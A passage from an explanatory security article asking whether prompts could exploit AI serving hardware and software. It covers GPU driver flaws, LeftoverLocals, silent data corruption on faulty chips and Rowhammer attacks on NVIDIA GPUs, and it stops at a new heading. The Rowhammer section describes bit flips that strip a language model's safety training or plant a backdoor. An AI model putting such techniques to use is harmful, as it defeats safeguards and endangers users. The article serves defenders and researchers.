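Some servers also let users upload a whole model. Ollama, another program for running models locally, did this without requiring a login. A model file lists the size of each tensor it contains, and Ollama used that size without checking that the file held enough data. While converting the tensor to another number format, it could read past the end of the data and copy the contents of nearby memory into the new model. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that an attacker could retrieve API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations this way. Cyera, the security company that named the flaw Bleeding Llama, estimated that it affected over 300,000 servers. Ollama fixed it in version 0.17.1. Someone who can only chat with the model can't carry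 out this attack, so an operator can prevent it by restricting who may create models.

### Why prompts seldom reach the driver

Besides loading kernels and allocating memory, the driver passes every program's commands to the GPU and decides which memory each program can access. Part of the driver runs inside the core of the operating system with nearly unlimited privileges. A memory-safety bug there can give an attacker control of the whole machine, whereas a bug in vLLM initially gives them only what the vLLM process can access.

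A prompt reaches the driver, if at all, as a block of bytes to copy to the GPU, and the driver doesn't interpret those bytes. The serving software chooses the driver commands from a fairly small set, such as copying a block or running a kernel with given dimensions. vLLM also reserves most of the GPU memory it needs at startup and divides it among requests itself, so a new prompt seldom leads to a new allocation from the driver. The sender can therefore mainly influence the sizes of copies and kernels, within the server's limits.

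A program running on the machine has far more freedom, because it can send the driver any sequence of commands. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-7639* describes a GPU driver flaw that software without special privileges could trigger with a sequence of improper calls. The calls caused the driver to fail while setting up memory, and the driver then didn't clean up completely. This could later let the program's GPU code read and change physical memory that it shouldn't have been able to reach.

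Web browsers give websites part of this access. Through the graphics interfaces WebGL and WebGPU, a website can supply small programs for the visitor's GPU. The browser checks and translates them first, but the website still chooses the instructions and memory sizes, whereas a chatbot user chooses neither. An attack of this kind would target the visitor's computer, not the server that runs the model.

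Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists 15 entries for the driver flaws NVIDIA published in May and gives the route of attack as local access. The most severe was a use-after-free bug, in which the driver kept using memory it had already released. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that it had a severity of 8.8 and could lead to code execution. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24193* covers an out-of-bounds write from the same year that requires local access and low privileges, so an attacker could exploit it from an ordinary account on the machine but not through a prompt.

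A much larger bulletin followed on 30 September, listing 114 flaws. Of these, 98 were in the driver, 63 rated high severity and 35 medium. They included out-of-bounds reads and writes, integer overflows and use-after-free errors, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026).

The other 16 were in NVIDIA's vGPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU. The only critical flaw of the 114, with a severity score of 9.9, was in the Linux version of the vGPU manager (HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026)). This is worrying for cloud providers because the manager separates one customer's virtual machine from another's, and the likely attacker is another customer sharing the GPU.

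OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing to researchers, drew a similar distinction in May. NVIDIA had published flaws in its driver, in Triton and in its language-model serving software at about the same time, and OSG judged the Linux driver flaws the most relevant to its members. On such systems, running other people's programs is the whole purpose. (GPUBreach, an attack that combines bit flips in GPU memory with driver flaws, also starts from a program on the GPU.)

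### LeftoverLocals

A program sharing a GPU can sometimes read another program's data without breaking into the driver. Each group of threads on a GPU has a small, fast working area called local memory. In *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024), the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left there. NVIDIA's GPUs, which run many large AI services, were not affected.

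The attacking program repeatedly runs a kernel that copies out local memory without first writing anything to it. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each run recovered about 5.5 MB. When the victim ran a 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp, this added up to about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. The reconstruction contained some errors. For example, according to TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*, the listener recovered "Facebook" where the model had written a similar name, such as "Google" or "Amazon".

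SecurityWeek reported that Trail of Bits' attack code could be less than ten lines long, but that it had to run on the same machine and at the same time as the victim's model. A prompt therefore could not carry out the attack.

GPU makers have since issued updates. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode for supported products that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to share a GPU. Developers can also clear local memory in their own kernels, but they must make sure the compiler doesn't remove the clearing instructions as unnecessary. A computer without the relevant update or setting may still be vulnerable.

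A related leak, this time caused by a software bug, appeared in vLLM in 2026. Some of its kernels expand compressed model weights into a freshly reserved block of GPU memory. They stored the weights' dimensions in too small an integer type, so a very large dimension could turn into a smaller number. The kernel then filled only part of the block, and the rest kept its previous contents. On a shared server, these could include another user's data, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026). The dimensions come from the model file, so an attacker would have to supply the model. The bug affected versions from 0.5.5 until 0.23.1rc0.

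### Have attackers used these bugs?

There is no public report of an attack on a live service through any of the vLLM or llama.cpp flaws described here. In its assessments of new vulnerabilities, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no known exploitation of vLLM's embedding flaw (MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164*) or its video flaw (MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778*), although it judged that attackers could automate exploitation of the video flaw. For the llama.cpp tokeniser flaw, it recorded only a proof of concept (MITRE's *CVE-2025-52566*). CISA also knew of no exploitation of the most severe driver flaw from May 2026, according to GCVE.

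CISA made the three serving-software assessments within days of publication, so they are poor evidence about what happened later. *vLLM 0.8.3*, an entry in a commercial vulnerability database, adds a little evidence about the video flaw, which it lists as absent from CISA's separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

Attackers do break into AI infrastructure, but by simpler means. In June 2026, CISA confirmed attacks on LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many language models. Any user with a valid key could run commands on the server through two functions for testing connections to outside tools, and a second flaw, in the web framework beneath LiteLLM, could remove the need for a key (Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026)). *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar,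 2026) describes attackers who sent Python code to Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, which ran it without proper isolation. They used the machines to flood other networks with traffic.

The security company Wiz saw much the same on decoy servers it had set up. Attackers stole credentials, mined cryptocurrency, ran commands and tried prompt injection, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

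Attacks that use a function that can run any command are more practical than memory corruption, because the function behaves the same way on every server. An attack that overwrites memory often has to match the exact software version and memory layout. It may take several attempts, and each failure can crash the server. An operator who sees only the crashes could easily mistake them for ordinary bugs, so failed memory-corruption attacks may go unreported.

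## Do defective or stressed chips fail on particular data?

An attacker could exploit a physical defect in a chip only if the chip failed on particular data and the attacker could supply that data. Some chips do fail on particular data. One core of a processor at Meta computed 1.1 to the power of 53 incorrectly every time, with no error message, but computed 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly.

Faulty AI accelerators can also fail only on particular values, and large companies find them regularly. Exploiting one through a prompt would be much harder, mainly because an outsider has almost no way to learn which values a particular chip gets wrong.

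### Why one number fails and another doesn't

A chip adds or multiplies by passing electrical signals through chains of logic gates, and the result has to settle before the next clock tick. Designers leave a timing margin, but a tiny flaw that slows one path through the circuit may use it up. Only calculations that depend on that path then go wrong.

For example, a simple adder with one slow carry connection could get 123 + 1 right and 999 + 1 wrong, because only the second sum has to carry through every digit. Real circuits compute many carries in parallel, so their failing values follow a much less obvious pattern.

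A flaw of this kind can arise during manufacturing. Manufacturers can rarely spend more than a few minutes testing each chip (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025, *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*), so some defective chips pass. Flaws also develop as heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of parts of the circuit. Heat and low voltage slow the gates further, so a borderline chip may fail only when it is hot or busy.

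A particle strike, such as one from a cosmic ray, can flip a bit even in a healthy chip. The flip happens once, at random, regardless of the data the chip is processing, so an attacker can't use it.

### The core that got 1.1^53 wrong

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a database that was losing files. Before decompressing a file, the software computed its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. On one machine, the calculation sometimes returned zero for files that were not empty.

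The failure looked random at first because the program ran in many threads on many machines. Once engineers had reduced the program to one machine and then to one thread, it failed consistently for certain values on core 59 of the processor. The table gives some of the results, with the fractional part dropped.

| Calculation | Correct result | Defective machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1^52 | 142 | 142 |
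| 1.1^53 | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1^3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1^107 | 26,854 | 32,809 |
| 1.1^−3 | 0 | 1 |

An outsider could not have guessed these failing values, but anyone who knew them and could choose the exponent and the core could have caused the failure at will. When Meta added the calculation to its routine tests, more machines failed it. So a value that fails on one chip may sometimes fail on others, perhaps because they share a design weakness.

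### How common are faulty chips?

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported the problem at Google in the same year, with a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. At Alibaba, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested over a million CPUs across 32 months for *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023). They found that 3.61 in every 10,000 silently corrupted data, and that newer designs were no better than older ones.

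Mitra and colleagues later reported a higher figure from Google, estimating that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption, whatever the type of chip. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 platforms, and they treat these as lower bounds because the tests miss some faults. Google also inserted checks into thousands of training jobs running on AI accelerators it knew were defective. The median chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every month and a half.

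Companies that train large models see the effects often because they use so many chips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a later and more careful count from ByteDance, where a detector run during 35 million GPU-hours of training found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. For a job with 10,000 GPUs, that is about one incident every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a NaN in the training loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). Meta's six interruptions amount to about half ByteDance's rate per GPU-hour, but a count of interruptions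 leaves out any corruption that nobody noticed.

These figures come from training, and the studies don't report a separate rate for fleets that serve users. The share of defective chips is probably similar, since training and serving use much the same hardware. But errors are harder to notice in serving, because a service seldom computes the same answer twice.

### GPUs that fail in a band of values

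ByteDance's engineers also studied 23 defective GPUs from its training clusters, one at a time (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *SDCs in the Wild*). They ran repeated matrix multiplications on three of them, varying the size of the input numbers and comparing every bit of the output with the correct result. In fp32, two made errors at every size tested, while the third failed only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.

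Lei and colleagues found the same behaviour on another GPU. They took a matrix multiplication that had gone wrong in training and scaled its two matrices up or down. The fault appeared only at some scales.

Errors can also depend on the number format. Zheng and colleagues compared formats on four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication. Three of the four gave wrong answers in fp32 on the general-purpose cores, but all four were correct in bf16 and fp16 on the tensor cores. This is reassuring for language models, which run mostly on tensor cores, but it doesn't always hold. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to the matrix unit in a single part of a GPU. That unit got bf16 multiplications wrong, while the ordinary cores beside it handled the same inputs correctly.

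An input that can trigger a fault may not trigger it every time. Lei and colleagues replayed one faulty multiplication 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Across the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of replays with an error ranged from one in 100 million to 100%.

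This explains why ordinary diagnostics miss many defective chips. Generic stress tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance, and the vendor's own tests caught only two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues tried them on. ByteDance now replays the exact training step that went wrong, with the same data, and compares the result with that from healthy GPUs. Monitoring a computation can also make its faults harder to catch. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate values, the error rate on two GPUs fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing.

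In one ByteDance incident, a hardware fault looked like a software bug. A GPU miscalculated a remainder that should have kept each token ID within the vocabulary. The program then looked up an embedding beyond the end of the table and crashed, although the code at that point was correct.

### What a wrong value does to a model

Ma and colleagues took 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption and paired each with a healthy one. They trained identical models on both machines in a pair, using a compiler that fixed the order of every operation, so any difference had to come from the hardware. After each attention or feed-forward step, they compared the outputs, then overwrote the faulty machine's values with the correct ones so they could measure each step's errors separately.

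Error rates varied widely between machines. On the worst, an average of 2.9% of attention output values were wrong, while three machines that had failed the provider's checks produced no errors in this test. Some individual values were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the combined effect on the gradients, which the training software uses to adjust the weights, never exceeded 5.1% of their size.

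In longer runs without the correction, the faulty machines' weights drifted away from the healthy ones while the training loss stayed almost identical. Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines also scored about as well as normal, but one finished with an accuracy of zero on a reading-comprehension task, compared with 91% on healthy hardware. Its loss had jumped near the end of fine-tuning. Similar jumps on other machines came earlier, and training recovered.

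Researchers also insert faults on purpose for more control over where errors occur. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that the effect of a fault while a model processes its input depends heavily on the fault's location. Faults in the calculations behind the attention scores caused lasting deviations in training. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) saw inserted faults spread NaNs, cause brief jumps in the loss and permanently alter the course of the weights. Repeating the latest training step when a detector raised an alarm was effective on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

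The usual way to imitate a fault is to flip one random bit, which may be too simple. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a GPU, using over three million hours of simulator time. It reported that the results included NaN, infinity and values wiped to zero, and that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors.

Most of these errors would probably not change a deployed model's output. To change it, a wrong value in one layer has to persist through all the later layers and then either be very large or occur when two tokens are nearly tied. Such an error also leaves the weights unchanged, unlike an error in training, so its effects normally end with the request.

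### Heat, load and power

An attacker who doesn't know which values make a chip fail might try to stress the chip instead. Stress makes faulty chips fail more often. Wang and colleagues examined 27 of Alibaba's defective CPUs in detail, and on six of them the error rate grew exponentially with temperature. One test failed only above 59°C, which was within the processor's normal range but well above its idle temperature of about 45°C. Another failed only if a more demanding test had run just before it and left the chip warm.

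Errors also became more frequent when Wang and colleagues made the processor busier while keeping its temperature almost constant. Ma and colleagues saw signs of the same effect on AI accelerators. Two of their machines made the most errors in the first few steps of training, probably because starting a run puts a heavy load on the system. Pausing at every step to compare values lowered the load, and one machine that otherwise made errors constantly made very few with these pauses.

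The values being processed affect the load on a chip, because a circuit uses more energy when its bits switch between 0 and 1. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews measurements of this effect. In 2022, Bhalachandra and colleagues multiplied two large fp64 matrices on an A100, first with one repeated value and then with random values. With random values, the GPU drew 67% more power, which was close to its design limit, and ran about 4% slower. Gregersen and colleagues later varied the values in several other ways and saw power change by nearly 40%.

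Power use depends mostly on how much the numbers differ from their neighbours. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), matrices that were half zeros used as much power as fully random ones if the random entries were spread evenly enough. Replacing the random entries with a single nonzero value sharply reduced power use.

A sudden rise in activity can also make the voltage dip, because the current rises faster than the power supply can respond. The gates then briefly switch more slowly. Chips have a safety margin for this, but a slow path may already have used it up.

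A prompt could therefore, in principle, make a borderline chip fail, but it has little influence over the chip's load. The power experiments changed whole matrices. In a language model, one of the two matrices in most multiplications contains the weights, which the user can't change and which already look fairly random. The experiments also measured power and speed, not wrong answers. A burst of long requests would raise the load more reliably than carefully chosen wording, but the GPUs of a popular service are busy anyway.

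### Changing the voltage or clock on purpose

Someone who controls a chip's voltage or clock speed can remove the safety margin directly. Lowering the voltage slows the gates and raising the clock speed gives them less time, so either can make a healthy chip compute wrong values. Plundervolt, an attack on Intel processors published in 2019, used a software interface to lower the voltage until multiplications gave wrong results. The errors occurred inside a protected area of the processor that even the operating system wasn't supposed to be able to tamper with.

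Plundervolt needed administrator rights on the machine. GPU servers normally restrict power and clock settings in the same way, and a request to a model, including its prompt, does not set them. The realistic attackers are the operator's staff, intruders already on the server, or a supplier who can alter the driver or the chip's firmware. All of them could usually change the model's answers more easily in other ways. Altering the voltage makes sense mainly against a system that protects its software from its own administrator, as the Intel system Plundervolt attacked did.

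### What would a prompt need?

An input-only attacker needs a chip that is already defective. The request must reach that chip, the prompt must produce values that can trigger the fault inside the faulty circuit, the fault must then occur, and the wrong value must change the answer in a way that is useful to the attacker.

We can make a rough estimate of the odds by assuming that each request runs on one randomly chosen GPU and that the attacker knows nothing about the defects. Only the first number below is based on a measurement, Google's estimate of 1,000 chips per million. The others are guesses.

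| Condition | Assumed chance |
|---|---|
| The request reaches a GPU that silently corrupts data | 1 in 1,000 |
| The defect affects an operation the model uses, but only for unusual values | 1 in 10 |
| The prompt produces those values in the faulty circuit | 1 in 1,000 |
| The fault occurs this time | 1 in 100 |
| The error changes the answer in a way that helps the attacker | 1 in 100 |

Multiplying these guesses gives one success in 100 billion requests. At a million requests a day, that would take about 270 years. If the model were spread over eight GPUs, each request would be about eight times as likely to use a defective one, and the wait would fall to about 34 years. Any of the guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but several would have to be wrong in the same direction to make the attack practical.

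Accidental errors would be far more common than attacks. At Google's defect rate, a fleet of 10,000 GPUs would contain about ten defective ones. If each behaved like the median accelerator in Google's tests, the fleet would produce a wrong output every four or five days.

The estimate changes most if the attacker already knows a prompt that gives a useful wrong answer whenever the fault occurs on one particular GPU out of the 10,000. The request must still reach that GPU (a 1 in 10,000 chance) and the fault must still occur (1 in 100), so the attack succeeds on average once per million requests, or once a day at the same pace.

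An outsider would probably struggle to get this knowledge. Testing prompts on another machine with the same specifications can reveal rounding differences and software bugs, but not this defect, because the other machine doesn't have it. Testing through the service is slow, since the attacker can't tell which GPU answered and ordinary rounding already makes answers vary. A cloud customer might be able to rent a GPU, find a value that makes it fail, and return the machine. Ma and colleagues describe a provider that tests machines when customers return them, but such tests miss faults that depend on unusual data. The attacker would still have to wait for the victim to rent that machine.

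Controlling the values may be the easier part. If the model's weights are public, an attacker can compute every intermediate value on their own hardware and search for a prompt that produces the ones they want, even many layers in. They can't choose the values freely, but they may not need to, because a model does so many calculations.

That abundance also works against the attacker. The bf16 format has only 65,536 bit patterns, which gives about 4.3 billion possible pairs. A model with 7 billion parameters does around 7 trillion multiplications to read a 1,000-token prompt, so each of a few hundred thousand multipliers does tens of millions. If one multiplier failed on a single pair of fairly typical values, ordinary traffic would probably trigger the fault within a few hundred prompts, without anyone crafting one. A fault that ordinary traffic almost never triggers must depend on something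 rarer, such as a particular running total, the values just before it or the chip's temperature, and an attacker would also find those conditions harder to reproduce.

A faulty chip may also not stay in service long enough for an attacker to use it. Zheng and colleagues found that error rates on faulty GPUs typically rise over time, which makes the GPUs easier to catch. Meta (2025) tests every machine during maintenance every 45 to 60 days, and runs other tests alongside normal work that cover the whole fleet within days. These tests will miss some faults, but an attacker can't know whether a faulty chip will still be in service next month.

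None of the fleet studies from Meta, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance reports anyone deliberately exploiting a defective chip. The companies' engineers sometimes needed weeks to find a failing calculation, even though they had direct access to the machines, knew something was wrong and could replay the exact data.

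## Can an attacker flip bits in GPU memory, and could a prompt do it?

A Rowhammer attack flips bits in normally working memory by reading it in an abnormal way, so the attacker doesn't have to find a defective chip. Since 2025, researchers have used it on NVIDIA GPUs to ruin models' accuracy and to take control of the machine that hosts the GPU. In each case they ran their own program on the GPU. A prompt has far too little control over memory access to do the same, though it could activate a backdoor that an earlier bit flip had planted.

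### How Rowhammer works

A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks. To read anything in a row, the memory chip has to activate the row, which copies all of it into a buffer shared by the whole bank. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells leak charge. Many activations in a short time can change a weak cell's charge enough to flip its bit.

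DRAM cells slowly leak charge, so the chip refreshes every row on a fixed schedule. To flip a bit, an attacker has to fit all the activations between two refreshes of the victim row. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) tested an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 graphics memory. The card refreshed each row about every 23 milliseconds, and the weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 activations.

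The memory also has a built-in defence, target row refresh, which tracks frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. On the A6000 it can track only 16 rows per bank, so an attacker can activate decoy rows to ensure that the row doing the damage isn't tracked. In the GPUHammer tests, only patterns of 17 or more rows caused flips. But activating decoys takes time, which leaves fewer activations for each row. The attack could make about 393,000 activations per refresh period, or about 16,000 for each row in a pattern of 24, which is not far above the 12,300 needed.

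The last defence is ECC. The cards in these tests appear to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the hardware correct any single flipped bit in the group and detect, but not correct, two flipped bits. Three flipped bits can look exactly like one flipped bit somewhere else, in which case the hardware wrongly flips a fourth bit and reports the data as correct.

ECC is optional on these workstation cards. On the A6000 it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI workloads by 3–10%, so some operators leave it off.

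### From eight flips to control of the machine

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues spent about 30 hours on each of four banks and found eight bit flips, or 16 per gigabyte. NVIDIA doesn't publish how memory addresses map to banks and rows, so they inferred the mapping from delays of a few tens of nanoseconds. They also spread the reads over many threads, because GPU memory responds too slowly for a single thread to reach the required rate. They attacked another program on the same card that was running an image classifier. One flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a well-known model, from 80% to below 0.1%.

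Three attacks published in 2026 targeted page tables instead of models. Each program on a GPU has its own set of addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations using page tables stored in GPU memory. This translation keeps programs out of each other's data. If an attacker flips a bit in an entry of their own page table, the entry points to a different location. With careful placement, that location holds another part of the attacker's page table, so the attacker's program can rewrite its own translations and reach anything in GPU memory.

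Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, averaged 129 flips per bank, compared with GPUHammer's two, by hammering the rows on both sides of the victim row and attacking several banks at once. They tested 25 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada generations, and nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. They could also make a page table entry point to the host computer's main memory by changing one more field in the entry. An ordinary user's GPU program could then read and write that memory.

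In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues achieved much the same by corrupting the page directory, the level above the page tables. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on the A6000. The RTX 3060 demonstration ended with a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine.

GDDRHammer and GeForge can take over the host only if its IOMMU is off. The IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. When it is on, an attacker who corrupts a page table can still access everything in the GPU's memory, but not the rest of the machine. According to Schneier, the default BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off.

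The third attack, from *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), works with the IOMMU on because the GPU writes only where the IOMMU allows. A GPU must be able to write to some main memory to exchange data with its driver, and the driver trusted that data. By corrupting the data, the attack made the driver write outside its own memory, inside the operating system, and so obtained a root shell.

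GPUBreach could also steal cryptographic keys and a language model's weights from other programs on the card. In another test, Lin and colleagues changed one branch in cuBLAS's machine code while it was in GPU memory. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The model's weights were unchanged, so checking them would not have revealed the attack. Google awarded the team a $600 bounty. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice.

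### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

None of these attacks worked with ECC on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that NVIDIA had recommended ECC in July 2025 in response to GPUHammer, and AMD's *GPUHammer* pointed owners of its GDDR6 cards to the same protection. This was sound advice at the time because ECC can repair a single flip in each 16 bytes, and the flips were so few that two almost never fell in the same 16 bytes.

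In *GPUThor*, a paper for the CCS security conference in November, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) made flips so common that some did land together. Earlier attacks had mostly activated the decoys about as often as the damaging row. GPUThor activates the damaging row 6.6 times in each refresh interval (about 1.4 microseconds between refresh commands), compared with once in GPUHammer.

This had been difficult because the GPU's memory system merges repeated requests for the same row, so many attempts to activate a row extra times had no effect. Lin and colleagues found a kind of access that the system does not merge. They also found that the countermeasure acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not once per interval as earlier work had assumed. This left room for longer patterns with more activations of the row that matters.

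With ECC off, researchers found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Ampere cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). The best attack on ordinary computer memory has reached about 550,000. Taking over a machine that had an A6000 took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's pattern, nearly all of it spent looking for a suitable flip, and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's pattern.

Across 16 banks on the four cards, they counted 387 cases of two bit flips within 16 bytes, which ECC could detect but not repair, and two cases of three flips. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

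They then turned ECC on for the A6000. The other three were rented from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. In four banks, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors, or about one an hour, and one triple flip that went undetected. On these cards, an uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. If each reset takes about 20 minutes, an attacker can keep the machine out of service for more than five hours a day. The card also retires the affected row after each error. It ran out of spare rows in one bank within 18 hours and reported itself as faulty.

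Lin and colleagues also gained root access in two ways with ECC on. After the triple flip, the hardware reported a successful correction and the program kept running, so the GPUBreach method worked even with the IOMMU on. After a double flip, the hardware reports an error, but programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them. In that time, the attackers used a corrupted page table entry to access main memory and change the record of their own privileges. This method works only with the IOMMU off. Preparation took about four days and the attack less than two minutes.

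| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000, ECC off | Control of the host machine | Works with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Not attempted | No |
| GeForge | 18 | With the IOMMU off | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Even with the IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | With the IOMMU off | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Even with the IOMMU on | Yes |

The flip counts come from the GPUThor paper. GDDRHammer reports an average of 129 flips per bank, or about 1,000 per gigabyte, which would barely change the comparison.

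ECC therefore makes these attacks slower and noisier but doesn't reliably stop them. The evidence that ECC can fail silently is limited to one triple flip on one card. But the A5000 had many more multi-bit flips than the A6000, so the A6000 is probably not the worst case.

NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026) summarises it for its members. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and IOMMU isolation together, and warns that ECC alone is not a complete mitigation. A driver update can't fully fix the problem either. NVIDIA also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance.

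Monitoring has gaps too. Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the card counts a triple flip as a corrected error. Better protection would need new hardware, such as stronger error correction or memory that counts the activations of every row.

### Which GPUs are vulnerable?

Every GPU on which these teams have reported flips uses GDDR6, but not every GDDR6 card is vulnerable to the known patterns.

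| Memory | Flips found | No flips found |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40, Ada versions of the workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

The A10, L4, L40, A30 and A100 are data-centre GPUs, so the results are fairly reassuring for cloud services that use them. The results for HBM (high-bandwidth memory) matter most because the GPUs that run the largest models use it. But the A30 and A100 both belong to the Ampere generation, so tests on them are weak evidence about the H100 and its successors, which use newer HBM. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports only that researchers tried and failed to compromise the latest graphics cards, which use GDDR7 memory.

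A failed attack is weak evidence that a card is safe. The A6000 looked nearly immune in 2025, with 16 flips per gigabyte, but a better pattern raised that about 7,000-fold a year later. HBM isn't physically immune either. GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after around 20,000 activations. GPUs with HBM3 or GDDR7 have error correction inside the memory chips, which can hide single flips, but multiple flips have defeated similar protection in DDR5, the current type of main memory.

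The Next Web raises the possibility that GPUThor could take over machines with an A100. The A100 can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, but Lin and colleagues point out that this would not stop a silent triple flip. An attacker would first have to flip a bit on an A100, which the GPUHammer team tried and failed to do.

### What a flipped bit does to a model

The effect of a flip depends mostly on where it falls within a number. Take a weight of 0.05 in fp16, which is about 1.6 × 2^−5. The format adds a bias of 15 to the exponent, so it stores −5 as 10, or 01010 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits changes the stored exponent to 26 and the weight to 1.6 × 2^11, or about 3,276, which is 65,536 times its original value. Flipping the last bit of the significand instead would change the weight only from 0.04999 to 0.05002.

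GPUHammer also reports that exponent flips do far more damage than significand flips. Across five image classifiers with fp16 weights, flips in the top exponent bit reduced average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%, while flips in the significand reduced it by about 0.02 percentage points. Some weights matter more than others, so the attackers moved the victim's data so that the flip would hit a different weight, and tried this up to 50 times per model. Eight attempts were usually enough to destroy a model's accuracy.

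The size of the jump depends on the number format. In bf16, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10^37, which is close to the format's maximum and likely to cause an overflow soon. In the 8-bit format E4M3, the same flip typically multiplies a number by 256, and no value can exceed 448. One flip should therefore do less damage to a model with 8-bit weights, unless it hits a scaling factor shared by a whole block of weights.

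Smaller changes to the right weights can be worse than ones that make a model's answers useless, because useless answers are easy to notice. Lin and colleagues cite *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025), which removes a language model's safety training with at most 25 bit flips, and *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which plants a backdoor in a neural network with one.

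A made-up example shows how one flip could be enough. The last layer of an image classifier computes each label's score by multiplying a list of features by weights and adding the products. Suppose one feature is normally about 0.1, and its weight for the label "speed limit" is also 0.1. Flipping one of the lower exponent bits raises that weight to 1.6. For ordinary images, the feature's contribution to the score grows from 0.01 to 0.16, which rarely changes the predicted label. But if the attacker designs a small sticker that raises the feature to 10, the contribution becomes 16 instead of 1, and the classifier labels a stop sign with the sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

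The attacker can flip only certain bits. Even on the A5000, only about one bit in 23,000 flipped in the GPUThor tests, so the attacker has to place the chosen weight on a memory cell that flips in the right direction. The flip changes the copy of the model in GPU memory but not the file on disk, so checking the file won't reveal it. Reloading the model removes the backdoor, but until then, anyone who can send the model an input containing the trigger can use the backdoor.

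### Could a prompt do the hammering?

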